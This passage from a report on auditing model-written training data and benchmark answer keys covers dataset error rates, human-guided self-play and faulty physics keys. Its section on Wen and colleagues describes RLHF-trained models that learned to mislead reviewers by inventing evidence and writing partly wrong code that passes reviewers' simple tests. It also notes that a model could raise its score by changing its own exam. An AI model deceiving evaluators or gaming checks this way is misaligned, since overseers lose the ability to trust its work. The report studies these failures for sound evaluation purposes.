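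More recent data has fewer errors, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a collection of competitive programming problems for which models wrote the tasks, solutions and tests, and a vote decided the tests' expected outputs. People checked 150 randomly chosen tasks and found that 90.0% were well defined, 87.3% had a correct reference solution, and the same share had correct expected outputs. The error rate for solutions was therefore 12.7% in this sample, but with only 150 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 19%.

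The audit also found that some tasks asked for a function without specifying the input and output format, and that their tests had empty expected outputs. This fault caused 94% of the wrong outputs and was easy to fix. The developers added a rule that rejects such tests before training. The audit describes the data before that change, so measuring the error rate afterwards would take a new sample.

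The medical audit by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, of 60 items from an earlier version of their data, was less precise. The clinician found unsafe recommendations in 6.7% of the items, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 16%. The interval for factual errors was 5% to 20%. An audit this small can show that a problem exists, but it leaves the true rate of unsafe advice uncertain by a factor of about five.

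The researchers also used two models as judges to screen 200 rows from each of the newer training sets. This covers far more data, but the judges often disagreed. On model-written patient cases, one judge flagged 26% of rows for one type of fault and the other flagged 8%. Only people's answers to some of the same rows could show which judge was more accurate.

### Using human labels to guide training

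A developer can also use human answers to improve self-play directly. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added human-labelled examples to R-Zero to make R-Few. The examples were a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

Each time R-Few's proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of the human examples, chosen at random. The solver trains on both the human examples and the proposer's questions, with extra weight on the human examples. A filter selects questions of medium difficulty from both sources.

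The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the data, R-Few beat R-Zero by 2.5 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger one. On the larger model, R-Few slightly outscored General-Reasoner, which was trained on the full collection. SPICE, which uses documents instead of labelled questions, scored 51.4 on the smaller model, higher than R-Few, and 55.4 on the larger one, lower than R-Few.

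The human examples seem to have kept the questions varied. In R-Zero, a measure of varied wording fell from 35 to below 20 during the first 50 steps, then recovered only as the questions became extremely long. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed steady. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the 11,600 human examples alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better self-written questions rather than the additional human data.

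R-Few uses human labels to steer training, not to audit it. A majority vote still sets the answer keys for the proposer's questions, and nobody compares those keys with the human answers. A consistent misreading can therefore enter the keys unless the human examples happen to correct it.

Labels used to guide training are poorly suited to auditing the result. Once the solver has trained on an example, its answer to that example is weak evidence of how it handles new questions. Using labels to choose when to stop training also biases the audit. Shafayat and colleagues used correct answers to 1% of their problems to find the peak before collapse, so the model's accuracy on those problems at that point is likely to slightly overstate its accuracy on new ones. A developer with 1,000 labelled items might use 700 to guide training and reserve 300 for the audit.

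The reserved items also become less reliable as a test when they are reused. If a developer changes a filter based on the audit results and runs the audit again on the same items, those items have begun to influence training. After several rounds, the filter may work better on the 300 items than on the rest of the data, and the developer needs a new sample.

### Mistakes that people miss

Reviewers can approve wrong answers, especially when the model has been trained on human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions whose correct answers they already knew. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually rewards a model for responses that a second model predicts people will like.

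In one experiment, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests for it.

Training raised reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely improved accuracy. With one of the two rewards for the reading task, the false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the reviewers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance for a choice between two options. On the programming task, the overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

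The trained models had learned to exploit weaknesses in how people check. On the reading task, they selected or invented supporting evidence. On the programming task, the student reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward imitated this by requiring a program to pass only the two easiest tests. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed the tests the reviewers tended to write.

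These experiments used small models that are now old, and the time limits made the reviewers' work harder. The correct answers to the reading questions also came from people, in groups of three to five with no time limit. The results are therefore stronger evidence against quick reviews of a finished answer than against human judgement in general. Having auditors answer before they see the model's argument removes the most obvious source of influence, but Wen and colleagues didn't test whether that would have prevented the errors.

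### Mistakes in human keys

People also write wrong keys. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks, most of whose questions came from experts, textbooks or examinations. They reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and found that 30 had a fault in the question or the key. In CritPt, a set of research-level problems, they found such faults in 21 of the 56 they reviewed.

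For the other four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only the 250 questions, out of 502, on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 143 of these rejections to a faulty question or key, 95 to the grader failing to recognise a correct answer, and 12 to mistakes by the model.

This is an efficient way to find faults, but it misses self-confirming errors, in which the model's answer matches a wrong key. Nobody reviewed the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer, so any such errors would have gone unnoticed. The 143 faulty items show that at least 28% of the questions were faulty, but they don't give an upper limit.

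Reviewing only the rejected answers also raises the model's score. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained after the audit. The model originally got about 95 questions right, and 95 out of 116 would be 82%, so removing questions it had failed can explain the entire rise. On CMT-Benchmark, its score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. This is stronger evidence that faulty questions had led to an underestimate of the model's ability, because the physicists reviewed every question and repaired 29 of the 30 faulty ones.

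Two physicists reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56 of them, or 29%. In 34 of those cases, they agreed that the model wasn't at fault but disagreed about whether the benchmark or the grader was. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake. A third review settled each case. When experts disagree this often, a single reviewer's verdict isn't a safe substitute for ground truth.

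#### TheoPhysEval

Sometimes a model finds a mistake in a human-written answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The answers are hard-to-guess numbers or short expressions, and the researchers gave the agents specific values so that a program could compare the results.

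*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of the problems. The researchers gave it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, but its response attributed the mistakes to the human solutions. The experts who had contributed the problems checked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, which implies that about one in ten of the original human answers was wrong. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted to writing one of the wrong answers.

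This is good evidence that expert keys contain mistakes and that a model can help find them, because Astra answered before it was given the human solutions and the experts made the corrections themselves. However, the re-examination began with disagreements, so it was much less likely to find a wrong key that Astra had matched. Unrelated mistakes would rarely lead to the same unusual number, but Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some experts used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the key and Astra's answer might occasionally share an error.

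Other researchers have used models to find faulty keys in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers manually reviewed exam questions that at most one of the tested models had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school statistics exam. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found several errors in the problems and official solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, and people then confirmed the errors. A Gemini agent later got full marks on the corrected exam. The human confirmation matters a great deal here because a model could raise its score by proposing changes to its own exam.

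### Settling a disagreement

When the model and the human key disagree, the reviewer needs a reason to choose between them that doesn't depend on trusting either one. One question in the physics audit asked for (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where the two angles separate pairs of stars. The key was −√2 and the model's answer was 2 − √2. The key had to be wrong because 1 − cos θ is never negative, but the model could have been wrong too. The reviewer found that the algebra in the human solution was correct, and that doing the last step of arithmetic properly gave 2 − √2.

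A developer can build this kind of check into the audit:

- *Choose an adjudicator who wrote neither solution.* The adjudicator first attempts the problem, or at least outlines an approach. Ansari and colleagues asked for such an outline in their audit of CMT-Benchmark.
- *Hide where each solution came from.* Both solutions should appear in the same format, since a model's answer may be more polished than an expert's notes.
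- *Find the first step at which the solutions differ.* The adjudicator then tests that step with a separate calculation, a simple special case or an outside source.
- *Allow more than two verdicts.* Both answers may be wrong, or the question may be unclear. One CritPt problem didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and they gave energies that differed by a factor of four.
- *Recheck some of the agreements too.* If adjudicators examine only the answers that a model disputes, every correction will tend to favour that model.

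For the four benchmarks with selective reviews, the physicists saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review before giving their verdicts. This probably saved time, but the experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that it could also have swayed some decisions. It is safer for reviewers to record their own answer before reading the model's objections, then note any change of mind and why.

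Adjudicators will be unable to settle some disputes, and counting those keys as correct would bias the audit toward a low error rate. Suppose they examine 300 keys, find 20 wrong and can't settle another six. The observed error rate is then between 6.7% and 8.7%, before allowing for sampling error. The developer can report both figures and leave the six disputed tasks out of training.
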